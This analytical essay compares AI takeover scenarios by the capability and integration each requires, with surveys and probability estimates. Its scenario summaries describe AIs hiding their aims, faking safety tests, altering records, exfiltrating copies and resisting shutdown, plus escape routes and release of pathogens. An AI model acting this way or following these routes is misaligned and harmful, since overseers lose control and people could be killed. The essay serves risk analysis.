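Past technologies give conflicting evidence about how much pressure people can resist. States built nuclear weapons but did not use them in every war where they might have helped. But the world kept burning fossil fuels long after the first plausible evidence of climate change. AI seems closer to fossil fuels as long as the profits come early and the harm comes late or falls on other people. It would look more like nuclear weapons if a company's leaders expected to be among the first victims.

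Applied to the takeover stories, the comparison gives roughly the following picture.

| Story | What the AI has to be able to do | Why people keep going, and for how long |
|---|---|---|
| Branwen | Find unknown software flaws, then invent a new training method and nanomachines | A researcher's deadline, for one night |
| Clymer | Break into military networks and design new pathogens | Rival companies a few months behind, for several months |
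| *AI 2027* | Fake the safety evidence and lobby well | A Chinese rival two months behind, for about three months |
| Christiano, 2021 | Corrupt or destroy sensors that machines built | Profit and fear of military weakness, probably for years |
| Christiano's "whimper" | Nothing beyond its ordinary work | Profit, for an unstated number of years |

Even Clippy's story contains a little competitive pressure. The researcher keeps his training run below a certain size because a larger one would require a month's notice and an ethics board's approval, and he would miss his deadline for answering a reviewer. The takeover in this story doesn't depend on a whole industry ignoring years of warnings, but Clippy has to do far more by itself afterwards.

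*AI 2027* fits the trade-off least well, because people give Agent-5 armies and factories even though it is already superhuman at almost everything. Martin and Clarke compare how much ability an AI needs, but Agent-5 keeps collecting more advantages than it needs because it cares so much about not failing. How integrated an AI is when it attacks is therefore a poor measure of how much integration it needed.

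AI is also widely integrated into the economy in U3's world, but much of that AI is Nova and similar assistants. Integration helps a misaligned AI most when people have integrated that AI itself, or others that will cooperate with it. A company that uses a rival's AI in its factories may even be harder for U3 to attack.

The speed of progress affects which of these combinations is possible. Christiano told Filan that his best guess was one to five years between AI that doubles people's productivity and AI that makes human labour obsolete. He thought Yudkowsky would see a good chance that the gap lasts only about a month. Nobody could build many factories in a month, so an AI that wanted to take over would have great ability but very little industrial integration. Over five years it could have both great ability and extensive industrial integration, though people would also have more time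 to discover what it wanted.

### When several AIs compete

Agent-4 stays at OpenBrain because it has no better place to go. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, from the AI Futures Project, OpenBrain's two close American rivals change this. Competition helps expose the danger early. One rival, NeuroMorph, releases a model under market pressure, and four patients die after the model removes a safety check from a hospital's medication software. Investigators find that the model knew about the risk and told nobody, and NeuroMorph more than doubles the share of its computing power spent on safety.

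By September 2027 Agent-4 has to prepare for a shutdown. If it copied itself to outside computers, it would have little computing power, no powerful allies and no excuse if anyone caught it. Instead, because it handles much of OpenBrain's security, it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy. China's leading AI, Deep-1, is also misaligned and agrees to cooperate.

In October a leaked memo about Agent-4 causes a public outcry. The President orders Agent-4 and Elara-3, a model from the other rival, Elaris Labs, to test each other. Agent-4 has altered its own records, and the results are ambiguous. The President still has Agent-4 shut down, because it is more likely than not to be misaligned. In Clymer's story, officials ignore a rival AI's accusations against U3 because companies that have fallen behind have an obvious motive to make them. In the Agent-4 story, the government supervises the tests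 and has another strong AI to use, so it can act on weaker evidence.

Agent-4 has already sent copies of itself to several computing sites around the world. On 5 November it publishes itself on the internet and offers its help to dozens of governments. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, start using it for minor tasks. As tensions rise, many countries put it in charge of targeting drones and cruise missiles. Competition thus gives Agent-4 some military integration within weeks, which is months earlier than Agent-5 gets it in *AI 2027*.

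This is the least believable step in the scenario. These governments know that the United States has just shut down the same AI, judging it probably misaligned, and connecting any new system to missiles usually takes much longer than a month. Fear of falling behind might persuade them to run Agent-4 on their own computers, but it would not help their armed forces install it much faster.

The two misaligned AIs now estimate that they have a 10 per cent chance of taking over. If they wait, they can collect more weapons, but the United States will use its far greater computing power to improve Elara-3 beyond them. Their chance of surviving the wait and then winning is falling, and in the simple model they should strike as soon as it drops below 10 per cent. But they could also use the threat of an attack to get a deal.

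The AIs first try to provoke a larger war. On 4 December Iranian drones hit an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure but goes no further, and the AIs conclude that they probably can't push the conflict far enough. They then contact Elara-3, which is loyal to its makers, and offer to leave Earth alone in exchange for most of the rest of the universe. Deep-2, the improved version of Deep-1, gets half of space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 gets the last quarter to look after for the United States and its allies.

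Three-quarters of space is better for the misaligned AIs than a 10 per cent chance of everything. The American side's choice is harder to explain. If it had a 90 per cent chance of winning and valued space in proportion to its size, it would accept a quarter only if it thought the war itself would be as bad as losing 65 per cent of the universe. The scenario's explanation is that Elara-3 wants to avoid both the deaths and the gamble. The deal is also easier to accept because most people probably care much more about Earth than about distant galaxies, so they lose little by giving up most of space to an AI whose unlimited appetites make it enormously valuable.

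The bargain also has to last until somebody can enforce it, because each side would be tempted to break it once it could win alone. For the first few months, inspectors keep about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power switched off and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips. Factories need nearly a year to make enough new chips that can run only Consensus-1, the AI that will enforce the treaty. The White House knows about the division of space, but most of the world believes the treaty is only about arms control. This is at most a partial takeover, because people keep Earth and a share of the stars, but they permanently lose control of three-quarters of the future they might have had.

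Rivals make waiting more dangerous for an AI, but they don't always force it to attack early, because they can also become allies or partners in a deal. Christiano's 2021 story has many competing AIs. When a reader asked why they didn't fight one another, he replied that they did so all the time, mostly in ordinary ways such as competing for restaurant customers. He thought that if many of them preferred outcomes in which people were deceived, they would still tend to bring those outcomes about. U3 never tries to make a deal with its rivals. Some are loyal to their makers and would probably report the offer, but others have strange goals of their own and might have accepted a share.

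## Whether low-integration routes are as plausible as the others

Clippy and U3 attack while people still run the factories and armies, whereas Consensus-1 and the machines in Christiano's 2021 story run most of both before they kill anyone. People who disagree about which kind of takeover is more realistic may be answering different questions, because "as plausible" can mean at least three things.

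### What "as plausible" could mean

A route is possible if no known fact rules it out, and stories are a good test of this. AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) collected imagined futures partly to check that abstract views about AI, including extinction scenarios, have a believable concrete form. But a possible route can still be very unlikely, like a royal flush in the first hand of poker, which has odds of about 1 in 650,000.

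"As plausible" can also mean similar in probability, either overall or at a given speed of AI progress. Speed matters because very fast progress makes AI more capable but leaves people little time to integrate it. Suppose, for illustration, that if progress is very fast, a takeover with little integration has a 15 per cent chance and one with a lot of integration has a 5 per cent chance. If progress is slower, suppose those chances are 2 per cent and 15 per cent.

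| Chance that progress is very fast | Takeover with little integration | Takeover with a lot of integration |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.6% | 13.0% |
| 50% | 8.5% | 10.0% |
| 80% | 12.4% | 7.0% |

The ranking of the routes changes when the chance of very fast progress passes about 57 per cent. Two people who disagree about how likely that is could therefore rank the routes differently, even if they agree on all four starting figures.

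Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defended a fast forecast in summer 2026 in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*. He expects AI to automate AI research fully around 2030 or 2031, and then to make four or five years' worth of progress in a single year. Five years' worth is roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and Anthropic's Mythos 5. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, suspected that shortages of computing power and data from human experts would slow this down. By the end he thought a large speed-up more likely than before, but still wasn't sure about five years' progress in one.

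Even Greenblatt's jump might start with a good deal of integration already in place. If it happened in 2031, people would have had four or five years after 2026 to put AI into firms, factories and armies.

### The case for a takeover with little integration

This case assumes that the AI is far more capable than people, that computer networks let it reach what it needs, that a few people can do the physical work, and that the AI can rebuild afterwards.

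AI improves fastest at tasks where a computer can check the result, which is a reason to doubt the premise about ability. Greenblatt thinks AI research is such a task, because a training run produces a score that shows even partial progress. Nobody can score a plan to deceive two governments or an unbuilt nanomachine in that way. An AI could therefore be far ahead of people in mathematics but only a little ahead in the skills a takeover needs. Greenblatt answers that skills carry over between fields more than Patel assumes.

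Kaj Sotala, who studies AI risk, gave a better answer in 2018, when he argued that an AI needs to surpass people at only one or a few "crucial capabilities", such as manipulation, hacking or biological warfare. This argument supports U3's plan much more than Clippy's, which ends with nanomachines. As of late 2026, the evidence of AI capability is good for hacking and mixed for persuasion, and neither skill would be enough to design a pathogen that worked on nearly the first attempt.

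The premise about networks is the best supported of the four. Defenders will also have good AI and can look for the same security holes, but they have to close nearly all of them, while an intruder needs only one. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had no permission to be on the internet. Using a computer to affect the physical world is harder, because few machines can do much without a person. U3 does it by talking to people, so the premise about networks depends heavily on the one about human hands.

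Every helper who knows the plan might reveal it. If each has a 1 per cent chance of doing so in a year, and they act independently, the chance that the secret lasts the year is 61 per cent with 50 helpers and 5 per cent with 300. U3 avoids the problem by lying to its laboratory workers. Greenblatt also points out that an AI can do most of the work with copies of itself, whereas human plotters have to recruit people they can't fully trust.

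The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows what a small group of willing people can do without such help. It recruited trained scientists and killed eight people with nerve gas in Matsumoto in 1994. The police acted so slowly that it was able to attack the Tokyo underground nine months later. But it lacked the skill that an AI might supply, and its attempts at biological weapons failed.

The weakest premise of the low-integration routes is that the AI could rebuild afterwards. Greenblatt accepts that an AI that killed nearly everyone would need to have robots or loyal humans ready. Even helpers who could keep a small AI running might be unable to restart chipmaking.

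An AI that left people alive would avoid this difficulty, but it would have to either rule them openly or hide from them. If it hid and let people keep building things for it, the takeover would start to resemble a high-integration one.

### The case for a takeover with a lot of integration

Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, describes the route to catastrophe he considers most likely. In it, AI systems design and run warehouses, factories and data centres, write most code, manage most investment firms, do most of the monitoring of other AI systems, and would fight any war. He thinks the AIs in such a world could take over if they all wanted to. He expects this to be true in good futures as well as bad ones, so the outcome depends on what the AIs want.

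When a listener objected to one of his assumptions, Christiano replied that almost any single claim in the talk could be wrong and some risk would remain. Each of his claims describes something that increases the risk, whereas U3 needs nearly every step of its plan to work. In early 2023, he thought people would probably be fine if every system trained with deep learning turned on them at once. They would very likely still be fine in late 2026, because people run the power stations and command the armies, though such a revolt would do far more damage to software than it would have in early 2023.

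The case assumes that competition forces people to adopt AI, that they keep adopting it despite warnings, and that the AIs hide their aims for years.

Competition works quickly in software. Christiano noted that an industry that doubles every year soon grows from billions of dollars to trillions, since a thousandfold increase takes about ten years. Factories and armies change more slowly. Robot installations grew by 11 per cent in 2025, and at that rate they take more than six years to double. A sceptic can reasonably conclude that economic integration will come soon, and industrial and military integration much later. Christiano's 2021 story allows for that delay, because he would accept a wait of up to 30 years, but *AI 2027* needs a superintelligence to shorten it.

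Patel disputed the premise about warnings, arguing that before any AI took over the world, other AIs would cause billions of dollars in damage or kill a thousand people to raise a quarter's profits, and society would insist on a real solution. Greenblatt agreed that there would be warnings, but he expects them to become rarer and more serious, because companies train away the misbehaviour they can detect and leave what they can't.

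If the number of incidents halved every year while the harm from each doubled, after three years 100 incidents that cost $1 million each would become 12 or 13 that cost $8 million each. The total harm would be the same, but a company could honestly report that it had cut incidents by seven-eighths. Greenblatt imagines that the United States and China both know they have only covered up the problem, but carry on because they are racing each other. He concedes that ordinary measures, such as careful testing and more openness about how companies fix misbehaviour, might well be enough. But he fears that people will fail to take them, and compares this with the handling of COVID.

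The premise about hiding is the hardest to accept, because it seems to require a conspiracy among billions of AI systems from rival companies. Patel couldn't see why an AI trained to serve its own firm would join a general uprising. Greenblatt replied that the systems are more alike than they seem, since companies train each generation partly on material from the one before. Google DeepMind once found its models constantly complaining that they were failures. The habit came from inherited training data, and it persisted even after researchers removed every example that looked gloomy. Other traits could spread unnoticed in the same way, and AIs that share a memory their makers cannot read could also pass on intentions.

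The AIs also wouldn't need to plan years in advance. In one of Greenblatt's versions, one AI begins a takeover and the others conclude that "now is a good time to jump in".

Christiano's talk explains how each system might learn to hide without any conspiracy. An AI that breaks a server gets a low score when someone finds out. It can learn not to break servers, or it can learn to stop anyone from giving it the low score, and both lessons fit the training equally well. He said it was unclear which one an AI would learn. Patel thinks the honest lesson is more likely than Greenblatt does, because companies can test millions of copies of a model in situations where it believes it could get away with cheating. Greenblatt worries that a capable model often recognises a test.

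One of Greenblatt's variants needs hardly any of these premises. In it, the AIs that a company uses to train its next model give that model their own aims, and each successor does the same until one is strong enough to take over. Few AIs have to cooperate, and hardly anyone outside the company has to have adopted AI yet. This closely resembles what Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*. A simple scale from low to high integration describes this route badly, because the AI has little power over the wider world but is trusted heavily inside the company.

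### How far the stories are evidence

Any agreement among the five stories is weaker evidence because their authors did not arrive at them separately. Clymer thanks Kokotajlo, Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, and Larsen co-wrote the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues. In *What 2026 looks like* (2021), Kokotajlo mentioned that various people had found Christiano's "tales of doom" useful. The same year, AI Impacts invited writers to an online workshop, *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)*, where they read one another's stories about the future, challenged the implausible parts and revised them. A typical challenge was to ask whether the American government wouldn't do something at that point.

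This kind of criticism improves each story but makes agreement among the stories less informative. Averaging correlated estimates poses a similar problem in statistics. If *n* equally good estimates all have a correlation of *ρ* with one another, their average is only as precise as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent estimates. Five estimates with a correlation of 0.7 are equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones. Nobody has measured the correlation between these stories, but it is surely high.

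Kokotajlo also wrote in *What 2026 looks like* that most stories are written backwards, from an ending the author has already chosen. He and his co-authors tried to avoid this in *AI 2027*. The stories about Clippy and U3 both refer to takeover in their titles, so the AI's success was almost certainly decided in advance.

*The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (Ihor Kendiukhov, March 2026) lists what well-known takeover stories share. The AIs hide by looking normal, use people to get round physical obstacles, gain a decisive advantage by copying themselves, and finish with biology or nanotechnology. The stories may be similar because their writers found the best strategy, or because they read one another. Their disagreements are more informative, because the writers knew each other's work and still differed enormously about how many factories and weapons an AI would need.

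Detail is another reason for caution. Clymer's story requires U3's malware to escape notice, its forgeries to start a war, its pathogens to work, its bases to survive and its helpers to rebuild. Suppose these steps have chances of 70, 30, 50, 50 and 40 per cent, each given that the earlier ones succeed:

0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.021

The whole sequence has a chance of about 2 per cent. If U3 did not need the war and the other chances stayed the same, the figure would be 7 per cent, because every added step, even a likely one, lowers the probability.

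Readers tend to find a story more plausible when it includes events that lead to the outcome. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group's typical estimate was more than three times as high, although an invasion followed by a break cannot be more probable than a break alone. By the same reasoning, the war in Clymer's story makes it less likely to happen, even though it makes the story easier to believe.

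### Many separate paths

Sotala's 2018 argument is the best counterargument to this multiplication. A critic can find fault with the details of any one takeover story, but other stories remain, and only one has to come true. If ten independent routes each had a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent.

Sotala builds his routes by varying a few elements. An AI might escape, or people might release it for profit, for crime, out of sympathy for it, because they trusted it, or because they were dying and had nothing to lose. It might also stay confined and still be in charge, because its advice has never been wrong and nobody wants to risk their job by ignoring it. Weak AIs might attack despite poor odds because they fear a stronger rival. Sotala counts a catastrophe that kills ten million people as a serious outcome in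 itself, so some of his routes end in disaster without any takeover.

But the routes are not independent. They all require an AI that acts against people's interests, and most require one that seeks control. If the chance of ever building such an AI were 20 per cent, no number of routes could raise the chance of a takeover above 20 per cent. Sotala's argument works best against someone who accepts that a dangerous AI will exist but doubts that it could find a way to take over.

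In an interview recorded in February 2025, Greenblatt sorted the possibilities into a few broad types.

| Greenblatt's route | Integration it needs beforehand | Closest story |
|---|---|---|
| Technology far beyond people's own quickly gives the AI military power | Very little | Branwen |
| An escaped AI gathers an industrial base of its own, then kills most people | Little, but it needs robots or loyal helpers | Clymer |
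| People give the AI everything while it hides its aims | Almost complete | *AI 2027* |
| Robot armies that people built turn on them | Mostly military | Christiano, 2021 |

He also considered extreme powers of persuasion, but doubted whether they were possible. He told 80,000 Hours that the story in which people hand over everything may be the most plausible. He did not dismiss the story of the escaped AI, and thought that AIs of about human ability might in principle take over this way if they were fast and extremely well coordinated. That weakens the usual assumption that a takeover with little integration needs a superintelligence, though such coordination would also be an extraordinary ability.

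By summer 2026 he put the chance of an AI takeover of any kind by 2040 at about 35 to 40 per cent. He added that if one happened, it would quite likely be for an odd reason he and Patel had not discussed.

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen and Goldstein, applies similar reasoning to how humanity could survive. Technical obstacles might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people might ban the research. Failing that, powerful AIs might have harmless goals, or people might reliably catch and disable the harmful ones. Disaster happens only if all four protections fail. If each had a 50 per cent chance of failing, the chance of disaster would be 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent; at 90 per cent each, it would be about 66 per cent. Harmless goals would prevent both Clippy's takeover and Agent-5's, but a rule that kept AI out of armies and factories would hinder only Agent-5.

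### What researchers think

The most direct evidence of expert opinion on the different routes is old. In August 2020 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a questionnaire to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. It asked them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide 100 per cent among the possible causes:

- a single hostile AI that quickly becomes able to dominate the world
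- several AIs that have learned to seek influence, as in Christiano's sudden breakdown
- AIs that pursue easily measured goals, as in his whimper
- a war that AI made worse
- deliberate misuse of AI
- anything else

The median answer was between 10 and 12.5 per cent for each of the five named causes, and 20 per cent for anything else. Individuals disagreed sharply, so the similar medians don't show that respondents found the causes equally plausible. For every cause, at least one person gave 70 per cent or more. Respondents' median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (a random answer) to 6 (certainty).

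On average, the group gave each named cause between 15 and 18 per cent. Averages, unlike medians, can be added, so Christiano's two processes together got 30 to 36 per cent, about twice as much as the single hostile AI. Those two processes involve a lot of integration and the single AI involves very little, so the group leaned towards the high-integration routes. Since entering the field, 69 per cent had also lowered their estimate for the single AI. But the group answered more than two years before ChatGPT was released, and the questionnaire did not mention integration.

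Newer surveys mostly cover whether disaster will happen, not how. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit on existential risk estimated the chance that humanity would die out or permanently lose power before 2100. Their median estimate was 25 per cent and their mean was 34 per cent, with answers ranging from 5 to 95 per cent. The organisers had invited people who already worked on such risks, and one critic complained that many guests had also read the same influential memos. In another survey, which compared AI researchers with the public, only 3 per cent of the researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI.

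Larger samples don't ensure that people estimate risk carefully or have the same outcome in mind. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who doubts that most people who answer such surveys do a careful risk analysis. The AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell ignored her invitation and suspected that junior people were more likely to reply. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) adds that some people who give a probability of "doom" mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Estimates that mix those outcomes can't show whether Clippy, which kills everyone, is more plausible than Christiano's whimper, which may kill nobody.

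### Three accounts from outside the set

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell another takeover story in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI named Sable escapes from its developer, Galvanic, steals money and recruits human helpers. It then secretly releases an engineered virus that causes cancers. Sable still needs people, so it doesn't try to kill them all. The survivors need cures that only AI can design, and they need robots to replace the workers they have lost. They hand over computing power and build robots as fast as they can.

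The Sable story combines the two kinds of takeover in an unusual order. Sable seizes enough power to cause a disaster, which then persuades people to grant it the rest. This avoids the weakest premise of the low-integration case, because people do the rebuilding themselves. The story still needs a virus that behaves as designed and a government that trusts AI after a suspicious pandemic. Yudkowsky and Soares don't present it as a prediction, but they are confident about the ending, just as someone playing a strong chess program can expect to lose without knowing the moves.

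Kendiukhov thinks most stories need brilliant AIs because they answer a sceptic who assumes that people will act sensibly. He argues that a less capable AI could succeed against defenders who make basic mistakes, since "ordinary chess is sufficient against an opponent who keeps forgetting the rules". He gives the example of a night at OpenAI when a programming error reversed a model's reward. Raters had been giving sexually explicit text very low marks, so the model learned to produce as much of it as possible while the staff slept.

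In Kendiukhov's scenario, AIs only slightly more capable than people develop a dangerous virus with the help of human sympathisers, slowly and partly in public. The sympathisers help because they find it exciting, believe in it or get paid. Some people raise the alarm, but those with authority are busy or don't believe them. The takeover relies on these human failures rather than on great ability or much integration, so it is an exception to the trade-off that Martin and Clarke described.

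A reader of Kendiukhov's essay answered that weak AIs are more likely to cause a disaster that stops AI development than one that ends humanity, because chip factories and research laboratories depend on many things going right. The reader imagined an internet so full of scams, viruses and sabotaged code that people returned to paper and stopped training large models. This seems right for AIs that stay weak. An AI that destroys its own suppliers has not taken over, so the essay is more convincing about the first ten million deaths than about lasting control.

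Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt both kinds of takeover in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish an AI's ability from its power to change the world, and argue that it gets that power when people deploy it. Important industries take decades to adopt new technology. An AI would have to perform well in minor jobs before anyone trusted it with major ones, and people can refuse to give it more responsibility.

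Agent-5 is the obvious difficulty for this argument, since it does excellent work in every job and would pass each test before being given more responsibility. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem that researchers can work on. That is fair for present models, which still get caught, but less reassuring if engineers rely on the same models to detect the deception.

They also predicted that AI would not greatly outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The 2026 experiments count somewhat against this prediction, but AI raised only pence more in donations than canvassers did, and the stakes were far lower than in a takeover.

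Their advice to withhold power would help most against takeovers in which people give the AI access. An army that kept its weapons under human command would limit Agent-5 to advising, and factories with human managers would leave Christiano's machines much less to take over. U3 and Sable don't need such permission at the start, so the army would have to stop them by guarding its networks and detecting a new disease early. As people get better at withholding power from AI, routes with little integration make up a larger share of the remaining danger.
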